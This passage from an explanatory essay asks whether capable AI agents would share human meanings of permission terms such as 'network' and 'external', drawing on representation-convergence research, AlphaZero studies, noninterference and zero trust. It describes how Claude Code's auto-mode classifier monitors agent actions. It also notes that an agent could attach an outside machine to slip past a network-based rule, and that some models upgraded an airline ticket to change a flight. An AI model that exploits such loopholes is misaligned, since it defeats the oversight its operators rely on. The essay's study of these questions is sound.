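|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent keeps its original goal and walks to the new right end. But de Blanc admits it is somewhat plausible that the agent should stop one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old model, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same cell, so the programmer never had to say which one mattered. In the new model they are different cells. The program selects the right end because its criterion rewards good predictions, and the fifth cell looks and behaves like the old fourth one. If the programmer had chosen the original cell because there was a power socket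 three steps from the left wall, the agent would go to the wrong place.

The method has other weaknesses. The program settled on several different maps that no small change could improve, so de Blanc ran it repeatedly and reported the best one. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The half-and-half match in the middle cell is harmless for a goal that can give partial credit, but it is a problem for a permission, which has to allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask.

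The example rule involves the same kind of choice. Suppose the administrator thinks of people as either staff or outsiders, and the agent later develops a finer model that includes a contractor who also works for a competitor. The contractor matches "staff" if the map has to preserve predictions about who can read internal mail, but "outsider" if it has to preserve predictions about who might pass records to a competitor. The two maps agree on ordinary employees and strangers. The agent's better model shows that there is a choice to make, but the right choice depends on what the administrator was trying to prevent.

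### Whether models become more alike as they improve

How often an agent faces such choices depends on how much its concepts change. If capable systems all settle on roughly the same description of the world, and people already use much of that description, later changes should be small. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different data, designs and purposes are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality.

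Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations of the world work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The first reason resembles Wentworth's requirement of general ability, and they likewise accept that systems built for a single narrow purpose might not converge.

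A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other's. They then compared vision models with language models, using about a thousand Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest representations in the vision model. They then found the ten captions closest to that image's caption in the language model and counted how many belonged to the same ten images. Language models that were better at predicting text had more matches with vision models.

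However, the overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between one and two matches out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement. Their mathematical argument also assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events, which they acknowledge is often false. They give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Permissions have the same problem, since a photograph of someone at a desk does not show what that person is allowed to approve.

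Several studies in 2026 reexamined the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that unrelated networks can look similar just because they are large. Larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more accidental similarity when there are few test inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that images no longer matched their captions, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

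Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its resemblance to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure that counts shared neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

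Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that vision and language models agree only coarsely about which items are neighbours. In a collection of a thousand images, a picture's nearest neighbours may have little to do with it, because the collection contains nothing closer. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might now sensibly find cars in the same pose, while a language model just as sensibly finds captions about the same make and model. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among the most recent, those with higher scores on reasoning tests were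 no longer more like vision models.

The latest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of this conflict to differences in how much agreement each study requires. The ten nearest neighbours among millions of items are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes from making a more detailed comparison. The paper also shows that the correction for large networks can remove a trend when applied to the best match across layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction. They therefore consider it an open question whether models are converging in the overall layout of their representations.

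The more detailed question is the relevant one for permission rules, because the hard cases are people like contractors and outside lawyers, not complete strangers. The results on images and text may understate agreement at this level, since a caption leaves out much of what a picture contains. Koepke and colleagues found that two vision models, or two language models, agreed far better than a vision model and a language model did, and that their agreement was much more stable as the collection grew. An agent and an administrator who read the same contracts and messages are more like two models of the same kind.

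### What models learn from people

Even perfect agreement among these models would be weak evidence that any capable mind would share human concepts, because they all learned from material people made. Photographers choose what to photograph, and internet captions describe what people thought worth mentioning. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is what one would expect from overlapping internet data.

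Some of the similarity does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found an average similarity of 0.612 after training, but 0.864 between untrained networks with random settings. It concludes that the trained models' similarity comes from shared designs and data, not from convergence on a common model of reality. The exact numbers are not very informative, because the study used the kind of overall measure that Gröger and colleagues showed can be misleadingly high. But the result for untrained networks shows that a high similarity score can arise without any knowledge of the world.

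*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that different models might converge on the same statistical description of their observations without this revealing a single underlying reality. The paper connects this to the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying which of several things a representation stands for when all of them trigger it. If an agent recognizes outsiders by their email addresses, the pattern of activity involved could stand for outsiders, in which case the agent is wrong about an outside contractor with a company address, or it could just stand for people without a company address. Finding the same pattern in a second agent would not show which of these it stands for, because both agents could have learned from the same unrepresentative examples.

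Permission vocabulary is an especially clear case of this confound. Language models are trained on employment contracts, privacy policies and software manuals in which people use "account" and "user" in roughly the same ways. If two models agree about these words, their agreement can be explained by the similar text they learned from. That agreement is useful to a company that wants to deploy one of them, but it does not show that a system that had not learned from such text would form the same concepts, or that a system that had would keep them if it came to learn mostly from its own experience.

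### Human concepts in a chess program

A fairer test would use a capable system that never saw human examples. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues chose AlphaZero for this reason in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). This DeepMind program was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. It plays far better than any person when it combines its neural network with a search through possible moves.

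McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside the network, such as whether a player still has both bishops and how freely a player's pieces can move (mobility). They took many of the concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more. For each concept, they used a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network can predict the concept's value in a given position. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on other positions, and repeated this for each layer at many stages of training.

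A probe might succeed because the concept is obvious from the board, or because a large network contains enough numbers to predict almost anything. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran probes on the board as the network receives it, and tested whether probes could predict random values from the network. Many human concepts were easier to predict from the network's inner layers than from the board, so the network had partly computed them.

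Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. At first, its estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material (the pieces each side had left). King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run produced very similar results, which suggests that the order in which the concepts emerged was not an accident of one run. However, AlphaZero's openings did not develop in the same way as human play had over the centuries.

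This system acquired many human concepts without human examples, and some of the subtler ones mattered more as it improved. But the probes recovered most concepts incompletely. They also show only that the information is present and easy to extract, not that the network uses it to choose moves. Similarly, someone might be able to compute the temperature of a gas from a model that has no concept of temperature. Probes can also find only the concepts that researchers thought to look for.

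### Chess concepts beyond human play

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people do not. It compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games with its activity on the same number from human games. The two sets of positions were about equally varied, but in one late layer the activity varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. Schut and colleagues treat this as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games involve something that human games do not.

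To find particular concepts, they collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered, and searched for a pattern of activity that distinguished them. They kept a pattern only if it passed two tests:

- **Teachability.** The researchers trained an earlier version of the network on example positions, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions that involved the same pattern. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, partly because the student had to start out choosing the teacher's move less than 20% of the time.
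- **Novelty.** The pattern had to be easier to reconstruct from activity on AlphaZero's games than from activity on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Schut and colleagues then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. In one position, AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, while most players would capture with a rook to continue their attack on the king's side. A strong player can understand AlphaZero's plan after seeing it, but would probably not have looked for it.

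Four players are too few to show how well people in general could learn such concepts. The selection also favoured concepts that other learners could acquire, so the result does not rule out concepts that people could never grasp. Still, it makes it less likely, at least in chess, that alien concepts would be wholly unfamiliar, because the new ideas mostly combined familiar concepts in ways that broke with traditional advice. Schut and colleagues suggest that people form habits about which concepts matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero has different ones. A capable office agent might similarly keep all the concepts in a permission rule but connect them in ways that the rule's author would not have considered, as some models did when they upgraded an airline ticket to change the flight.

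### Why chess says little about institutions

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that some kinds of human concepts are more likely than others to survive as AI systems become more capable. Concepts of familiar objects, such as dogs and tables, will probably survive, since there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are likely to change. Modern physics has replaced most of what the ancient Greeks believed about matter, but our concept of a dog is much the same as theirs. The essay's third group is concepts that people invent for a particular purpose, such as a chess pawn. Nobody would think of grouping certain bits of wood together as pawns without the game.

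AlphaZero did not have to discover what a pawn is, because its network receives the board in separate layers, one for each type of piece, and the software that runs the game enforces the rules. So although a pawn might look like an institutional concept, AlphaZero is not an example of a system that learned one without human help. The concepts it did learn for itself, such as king safety, follow from the rules. A king's safety does not depend on anyone believing or agreeing that it is safe.

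An office agent has to keep track of what people currently accept and record, which AlphaZero never had to do because the rules of chess don't change during a game.

The chess studies avoid human examples, but chess has no institutions. Language models learned their extensive knowledge of institutions from people. A test that avoids both limitations would train an agent without human writing, in a world where other agents keep records, make agreements and sometimes change them. If the agent learned to distinguish valid authorization from the mere ability to act, that would be much better evidence that authorization is a natural concept.

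### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, has written that an AI system does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In June 2024, Wentworth wrote that this view best explains their different levels of pessimism. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what Wentworth would expect if the natural abstraction hypothesis were badly wrong.

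In the extreme case, nobody could reliably translate human concepts into the AI system's model, so giving the system human values would be impossible. Wentworth points out that the less ambitious fallback many people hope for, a system that simply does what its instructions mean, would fail too, because the system's model would contain nothing that reliably matched the meaning of the words. Attempts to read the system's thoughts would also be unreliable. In the less extreme case, which Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky expects, a translation exists but is very long in the system's own terms, so people would need great precision to get it right.

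Wentworth wrote that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, and gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. Wentworth had earlier estimated the chance that the hypothesis holds and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, first at about 70% and then at 85% or more. These figures are personal judgements. Wentworth was less sure that human values are natural abstractions, partly because they vary so much between cultures.

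Nate Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares Wentworth's hope that capable minds will converge but doubts that the mathematics supports it. He found that an early theorem of Wentworth's applied only to an infinite number of variables, so it did not cover windows, for example, because there are finitely many of them. The later theorem on natural latents avoids this problem because it works with as few as two observations. Soares also objected that a related result assumed that a small summary exists, when the hard question is why the world so often provides one. The later theorem does not answer that question either. Soares guesses that any definition loose enough to include windows will admit many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and objectives will determine which of them it uses.

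Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was less sweeping than the original claim. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI system, and he expects some overlap with human concepts wherever the system is just predicting the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts that involve actions, and much less in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what people find easy depends on how human minds work, and a system that does not experience effort might have no such category. There is little evidence about concepts that involve actions. Most tests of convergence have used still images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for models that predict the effects of actions.

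Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably direct an AI system towards any goal its builders choose, even with a good translation. Wentworth doubted that guess because he had no confidence in those methods either. They therefore agree that shared concepts would not be enough to make a system obey.

One commenter replied that an agent that has to predict people may need even the concepts that depend on human internals. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps predict what mistakes students will make on it.

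Another commenter asked for examples of concepts that are not reflective, and the reply listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Someone objected to "marriage" because, after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say that two people were never married while someone else says that they were. But an agent could predict both answers from church and court records without resembling either speaker. It would only need to find out which authority a person meant when asking whether the couple had been married.

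## What "network" means physically and administratively

"Network" seems more likely than the other boundary terms in the example rule to mean the same thing to a mind unlike ours. Cables and radio signals exist whatever people believe about them, and an agent that works through computers has to know which machines it can reach. But people use the word in at least three ways, and "It may not connect outside the company network" does not specify which.

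In the physical sense, a network is a set of machines joined by links that carry signals. Two glossaries define it similarly, and neither definition mentions an owner. The main definition in NIST's glossary entry *network* is a system of interconnected components, which may include routers, hubs and cabling. SEBoK's *Network (glossary)* (2025), from a reference work for systems engineers, repeats a simpler definition from a 1993 international standard: "nodes and interconnecting branches".

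On the information-flow reading, a network is a set of things among which information can travel by any means. In *Tending Adam's Garden* (2000), the immunologist Irun Cohen defines a network as a system in which a change in one component can affect the others. This definition would cover immune cells, computers, and an office where someone carries files down a corridor.

On the administrative reading, a company's network is the set of machines that the company runs. NIST uses this reading to distinguish internal from external networks. Its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, defines an external network as "A network not controlled by the organization". The entry for *remote access* gives the internet as the standard example of an external network. Under NIST's definition of *internal network*, a network is internal if the organization's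 employees or contractors directly control its security measures. The organization usually owns such a network, but need not.

The glossary also includes a definition from guidelines on digital identity, in which a network is an open medium for carrying messages, "typically the internet". A person who used the word this way and said "keep this off the network" would be referring to the internet, which the example rule places outside the network.

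### Machines on which the readings disagree

If "network" literally means everything that is wired together, the rule forbids almost nothing. The office's cables run to a router, which connects to an internet provider, which connects to nearly every other machine online. For the rule to have some effect, the reader has to draw a boundary, and the edge of the office's own cables and wireless signals is an obvious place. But this boundary is awkward for a company with two offices, because the connection between them usually runs through a telecommunications company's equipment, which other customers share.

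In the table below, the wiring reading treats the edge of the office as the network's boundary. The virtual private network in the second row is an encrypted connection across public lines that lets a distant machine work as though it were in the office.

| Machine | On the office's cables or wireless? | Can it exchange information with the office computers? | Does the company administer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
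| A contractor's own laptop, plugged into the office cable | Yes | Yes | No |
| A rented cloud server, joined by a virtual private network | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company computer in another room that gets files only by memory stick | No | Yes | Yes |
| A visitor's phone on guest wireless, blocked from the office computers | Yes | No | No |
| The company's security cameras, on the office cables but blocked from the office computers | Yes | No | Yes |
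| A company laptop, switched off in a drawer | No | No | Yes |
| A public website | No | Yes | No |

Each reading of "network" includes some machine that another leaves out, so none is simply a stricter version of another. An agent that is unsure which one the author meant therefore can't stay safe by picking the strictest.

The contractor's laptop is hard to classify even when "network" is read administratively. NIST's definition of an internal network allows contractors to control the security measures, but its rules on external systems, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-20*, classify personally owned devices and "systems managed by contractors" as external. The two are compatible if the definition refers to contractors who look after the company's machines and the rules refer to contractors who look after other machines. An agent would have to know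 which arrangement applied, and it could not tell from where the laptop was plugged in.

The cloud server is in a building that belongs to somebody else, and its messages cross public lines. The connection can still be internal under NIST's definition, because encryption between endpoints that the organization controls "provides the same effect" as direct control of the network, at least for confidentiality and integrity. This means that outsiders can't read the messages or alter them unnoticed. The definition doesn't cover whether the connection will keep working, which still depends on whoever runs the lines.

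The administrative reading can include too much, as it does with the payroll computer that gets its files by memory stick. If the company deliberately kept that computer off the cables, the administrator probably does not want an agent to treat it like any other machine on the company network. The wiring is a better guide to the intended meaning in this case, but the administration is a better guide for the contractor's laptop.

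Sometimes a single machine is on both sides of a company network's boundary, so it would be odd to ask whether it is inside or outside. For example, an employee working from home might connect a laptop to the company network and to a household printer at the same time. NIST calls this split tunneling and tells organizations to prevent it unless they have secured the connection, since it can open an unauthorized route to the outside.

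The information-flow reading has a more basic problem when applied to this rule. If the network is everything with which the office computers can exchange information, it includes every public website they can reach. The agent could then never connect outside the network, because anything it reached would be inside. The author is also unlikely to have meant that no information may leave the company's machines, because the next sentence of the rule lets the agent send customer records to external parties if a user approves. The information-flow reading is therefore probably not what the author meant by "network", though the author may have been worried about leaks.

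### Why a capable agent would track links and flows

Any agent that predicts well has to know what can affect what. To work out whether a message will arrive, why a server has slowed down or how far a fault will spread, it needs some record of which machines are connected and what passes between them. This need does not depend on the agent's goals or on human language.

Suppose an observer records the traffic among a company's machines for two consecutive weeks. The observer could probably use either week alone to list the pairs of machines that regularly exchange messages, so the list is approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then implies that the list could be approximately recovered from any other agent's model that explains how the two weeks are related and makes the same predictions about the traffic. The argument is weaker for a link that carries one message a year,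 because it doesn't appear in most weeks' traffic. Whoever writes a rule is also likely to overlook a forgotten connection like this.

There is also an exact definition of the absence of information flow. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. They describe a system as a machine that is always in some state. Users give commands that change the state, and what each user sees depends on the state. To find out whether one group of users, $G$, can affect a second group, $G'$, take any sequence of commands $w$ and delete every command that came from $G$. Call the shortened sequence $P_G(w)$. Group $G$ does not interfere with $G'$ if

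$$O_u(w) = O_u(P_G(w))$$

for every possible sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$, where $O_u(w)$ is what $u$ sees after the commands in $w$. In other words, nobody in the second group could ever notice whether the first group had done anything.

Suppose an agent creates a file, and a person at another company then asks the system whether the file exists. If the system answers correctly, the answer is yes but would have been no without the agent's command, so the agent interferes with that person. If the system rejects all such questions from outsiders, the person sees the same refusal whether or not the agent created the file. The agent then does not interfere with that person, as long as nothing else it could do would change what the person sees.

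The definition does not refer to cables, companies or ownership. Goguen and Meseguer note that its "users" can be programs, and that their approach applies equally to systems without computers. An agent that had never heard of a company could use the definition to work out which parts of a system were isolated from which others. This makes information flow a strong candidate for a natural abstraction.

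But the test covers only what the modeller puts into the machine. Goguen and Meseguer set aside whatever users learn in other ways. Suppose the agent puts a customer's name on a screen, and an employee reads it and types it into a message to a friend. The typed message is the employee's command, so it stays in the sequence when the agent's commands are removed, and the friend sees the same thing either way. The test finds no interference, although the name has travelled from the agent to the friend. To detect this, the modeller would have to treat the employee as part of the system. Similarly, a model of the office that left out the person with the memory stick would show the payroll computer as isolated.

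The test is also very strict, since any visible effect, however trivial, counts as interference. Researchers have since proposed many variants, some looser and some for nondeterministic systems. A company that does business with the outside world cannot want total noninterference, so it has to choose which information flows to prevent. Goguen and Meseguer leave that choice to the people who use the system. They propose to find out what a community needs, express those needs formally, model the system, and verify that the model meets the needs. They regard only the verification as purely mathematical.

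*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) points out that information can also leave a system through channels that nobody would call a network. An agent far more capable than the rule's author would probably know of more such channels, and the word "network" gives it little guidance on whether the rule covers them.

### Boundaries that statistics can find

Noninterference describes isolation, but the rule needs a boundary. A Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s, is a boundary defined by probabilities. Let $I$ be everything that happens on the office computers in a day, and $O$ everything that happens on machines elsewhere. A set of variables $B$ is a Markov blanket between them if

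$$P[I, O \mid B] = P[I \mid B]\; P[O \mid B]$$

so that someone who knows $B$ learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. This is the mediation condition again, with the boundary in place of the latent variable. If all contact with the outside passes through one router, a full record of the router's traffic comes close to being a Markov blanket.

The traffic through the office router is only approximately a Markov blanket, because activity on the two sides can be correlated without any communication between them. On a public holiday, the computers in this office and in other offices are all idle, so the blanket would have to include the holiday as well as the traffic. A Markov blanket depends on what an observer could predict, whereas noninterference depends on what would change if someone's commands were missing. The statistics can still help find hidden connections. If a file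 keeps turning up elsewhere soon after it appears in the office, and the router's record does not explain it, some other path probably exists.

However, a system of any size contains many Markov blankets. The traffic on a laptop's cable roughly separates that laptop from everything else, and so does the traffic on the link to a floor, a building or an island served by a few undersea cables. A company with two offices has a statistical boundary around each, and the contractor's laptop falls inside one of them. Charlie Steiner's objection that there are too many natural abstractions applies fairly strongly here. An agent can discover all these boundaries without human help, but the probabilities do not mark any of them as the company's.

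To identify a company's network in the administrative sense, an agent has to know what the company administers. It could learn part of this from the machines by observing who logs in to change their settings. But a thief with a stolen password can change the settings too, and the company would then say that someone had broken into its network, not that the network had become smaller. To distinguish the thief from the administrator, the agent needs contracts, staff lists or something else that shows whom the company has put in charge. "The company network" is therefore at least partly an institutional term, even though "network" is physically grounded when it refers to wiring or information flow.

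### How a better theory splits a term

The author of the rule may never have chosen among these readings. The philosopher Hartry Field analysed a similar case from physics in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Isaac Newton used "mass" as the name of one quantity, but special relativity has two that could fit it. Proper mass, $m_0$, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, $m$, increases with a body's speed $v$:

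$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres per second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so nothing that Newton could measure would have made him choose. At 87% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about twice proper mass.

Newton's other beliefs do not settle which quantity he meant by "mass". He held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, but also that a body's mass is the same however fast it moves, which is true only of proper mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word referred to, and said that it "partially denoted" both. A sentence of Newton's is true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and neither if it is true for one and false for the other. "The Earth has more mass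 than an apple" is therefore still true. Most physicists now use "mass" for proper mass, but that later decision does not show what Newton meant.

"Network" can become ambiguous in the same way. In a small office with no internet connection, the same dozen machines might be wired together, exchange files only with one another, and belong to the company. An administrator there could write "the company network" for years without needing to decide which of these three properties defines it. The three definitions stop picking out the same machines once the company rents a cloud server and lets contractors bring their own laptops, much as "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" stopped referring to the same place when de Blanc's corridor grew by a cell.

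A more capable agent would keep every component of the old concept of a network, and would know the wiring, the flows and the company's administrative arrangements in more detail than the administrator does. But as with de Blanc's maps, the agent could not tell from its better model which component the rule refers to, and the rule's author may not have meant any one in particular.

Field's account suggests a cautious policy for the agent. It could connect freely to machines that are inside the network on every reading, never connect to those that are outside on every reading, and ask about the rest. The agent would then respect what the author settled without guessing at what the author left open. But all seven machines in the table fall into the last group. The agent might need the cloud server hundreds of times a day, and asking each time would soon cause approval fatigue.

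Unlike Newton, the administrator can still tell the agent what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to prevent leaks, the contractor's laptop is the main concern, because its owner takes it home. If it is meant to stop malicious software from spreading, the payroll computer may matter more, since the company isolated it to keep such software out. Knowing the purpose could settle many cases but would not settle all of them, and a company may well have several purposes that conflict over the same machine.

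### How engineers stopped relying on the network's edge

Security engineers have already dealt with this split. In the older approach, an organization put a barrier between its own network and everyone else's, and trusted what was inside. NIST's *DMZ* still describes a buffer zone between a "more trusted" internal network and a "less trusted" external one. One barrier could work for the wiring, the flows and the administration as long as all three had roughly the same boundary.

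The physical and administrative boundaries of networks later stopped matching. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes organizations with several internal networks, remote staff and cloud services, and concludes that they have no single, easily identified perimeter. Machines on such an organization's network may belong to visitors or contractors, and some of its own resources run on other people's equipment. The barrier around the network also did little to stop an attacker who had got past it, because everything inside was trusted.

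Engineers had been discussing the problem for years. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, popularized "de-perimeterization", and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust". Rose and colleagues state its central principle: "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from a machine wired into the office network has to meet the same security requirements as one from a café. The organization assumes that an attacker is already on its network and decides on access separately for each session. Permission to use one resource does not automatically carry over to another.

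Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport. Passengers go through one checkpoint and then move about the boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have passed it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible. Zero trust moves the checks closer to each resource, as if every gate and shop had its own checkpoint.

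The engineers stopped using "network" to decide whom to trust, without settling which reading of the word was correct. The physical concept is still useful to them for keeping connections running and watching traffic, and the system can still consider a request's network location as one of several facts. Many definitions of zero trust also still refer to perimeters, only smaller ones. Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to combine zero trust with perimeters while they modernize.

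The company could similarly revise its rule to name the resources the agent may use and set conditions for each, instead of forbidding connections outside the network. The agent would then gain nothing by attaching an outside machine to the company network, because being on the network would not make the machine permitted. Defining "network" physically does not prevent this workaround, because an agent can change physical facts as well as institutional ones.

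But the revised rule depends more heavily on other boundary terms. Under zero trust, the system decides whether to allow a request based on who or what is making it, the account and device used, and what the organization permits that combination to do. Rose and colleagues say that an organization has to define its resources, its members and the access those members need. An agent could map every cable in the building without learning any of this.

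## Why "external" depends on a point of reference

The example rule forbids the agent to send customer records to external parties unless a user approves. To apply it, the agent has to know what the parties are external to. An employee in the Paris office is outside the London office but inside the company, and the company's bank is outside the company but may be inside the same country. "External" therefore expresses a two-place relation, which holds between a thing and a reference point:

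$$\text{External}(x, r): \quad x \text{ lies outside the boundary of } r$$

The rule mentions parties but doesn't say what they are external to. Each possible point of reference makes "external" cover a different set of parties. An agent could know where every machine is, what it is connected to and where every message goes, and still not know which set the author had in mind.

### Words that need a context

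Philosophers have studied this kind of dependence mostly in indexicals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* defines roughly as expressions whose reference can shift from context to context. "I", "here" and "tomorrow" are standard examples. David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in such words. The character of "I" is the convention that it refers to whoever is speaking, and its content is the person it refers to on a particular occasion. When Mary and John both say "I am hungry", "I" has the same character but different content.

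"External" has one meaning, but its point of reference can be anything with a boundary. It is like "I", which has one meaning but can refer to any speaker. An ambiguous word such as "bank" is different because it has a small, fixed number of meanings. "Network", with its three readings, is more like "bank".

"External" is not on the usual lists of indexicals, but it works much like "local", "neighbor" and "enemy", which some theorists add to them. Condoravdi and Gawron, in *The Context-Dependency of Implicit Arguments*, analyse words such as "local" as relations with an implicit argument, a reference point that context must supply when the speaker doesn't. Other philosophers explain the same behaviour without assuming a hidden element in the sentence. The dispute makes little difference to a permission that uses "external", because on every explanation something other than the word has to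 supply the reference point.

Words also differ in how much their reference depends on what the speaker intends. "Tomorrow" refers to the day after the speaker says it, even if the speaker has a different day in mind. "Here" normally includes the place where the speaker is, but the speaker's intention determines how far it extends. Someone who says "it's cold in here" probably means the room, and someone who says "the trains are always late here" may mean the whole country. "External" depends even more on intention, because the boundary need not surround the speaker. A doctor who writes "external injuries" means external to the patient.

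The word "left" shows why better measurements would not help. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a scene with a ball, a car and a woman. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right from the car's own. All three descriptions are correct for the same arrangement. Even after a viewer is chosen, the description can depend on the language, because conventions differ for objects with no front of their own. In English, the front of a ball is the side nearest the viewer, while in Hausa it is the far side. Tamil has the same front as English but swaps left and right.

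The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses David Lewis's thought experiment about an extreme case of this kind of ignorance. Two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and no further fact about the world would tell him.

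An agent that doesn't know what "external" refers to has an easier problem than Lewis's gods, because what the rule's author meant is an ordinary fact about a person, and the author can usually tell the agent. But some permissions do raise the gods' problem. A rule that treats "the project you are working in" as trusted sets a different boundary for each running copy of an agent. A copy with complete logs of all the others would still need to know which copy it was before it could apply the rule.

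### How auto mode fills the blank

Claude Code's auto mode relies on a boundary of this sort. A model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions, and one of its jobs is to stop sensitive data from being sent to places the user has not chosen to trust. Its reference point comes from a list of trusted places called the environment, which Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says it uses "to decide what 'external' means". In Kaplan's terms, the list fixes the word's content without changing its character.

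By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory (the folder the agent started in) and the remotes of the code repository there, which are the online copies the project exchanges changes with. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier treats everything else as external until someone configures it as trusted. What counts as external by default therefore depends on the session. If a developer runs two sessions in unrelated projects on one laptop, each project is internal to one session and external to the other.

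Something can be stored locally and still be external. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an early default rule under which being "local on disk" does not make code trusted if the agent copied it from an external source during the session, so the code's origin matters more than its current location.

An organization extends the boundary by adding entries for its other repositories, internal web domains, storage buckets (containers for files on rented cloud servers), key services and private source of software packages. One of Anthropic's sample entries, for an imaginary company called Acme, is "Trusted cloud buckets: s3://acme-build-artifacts, gs://acme-ml-datasets".

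Suppose an agent at Acme has just built a new version of a program and tries to upload it to `acme-build-artifacts`:

1. No fixed permission rule covers the command, so Claude Code passes it to the classifier.
2. The bucket is not in the working directory or among the repository's remotes, and nobody has listed it. The classifier treats it as external and blocks the upload.
3. An administrator adds the entry to the organization's settings.
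4. The agent tries the same command again. The bucket is now on the list, so the classifier treats it as internal and lets the upload through.

Between the second step and the fourth, the bucket stayed on the same disks in the same data centre, Acme still owned its contents, the same people could open it, and the agent's connection to it did not change. If $r_0$ is the default boundary and $r_1$ is the boundary with the new entry, then $\text{External}(\text{bucket}, r_0)$ is true and $\text{External}(\text{bucket}, r_1)$ is false, and both stay that way as long as the lists don't change. The administrator changed which boundary the classifier uses.

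The bucket was internal to Acme all along, but the classifier did not make a mistake, because it was not judging whether the bucket was internal to Acme. It also had no reliable way to tell Acme's buckets from a stranger's, since anyone can put "acme" in a name. The list records which places the organization trusts, and it can be incomplete or out of date.

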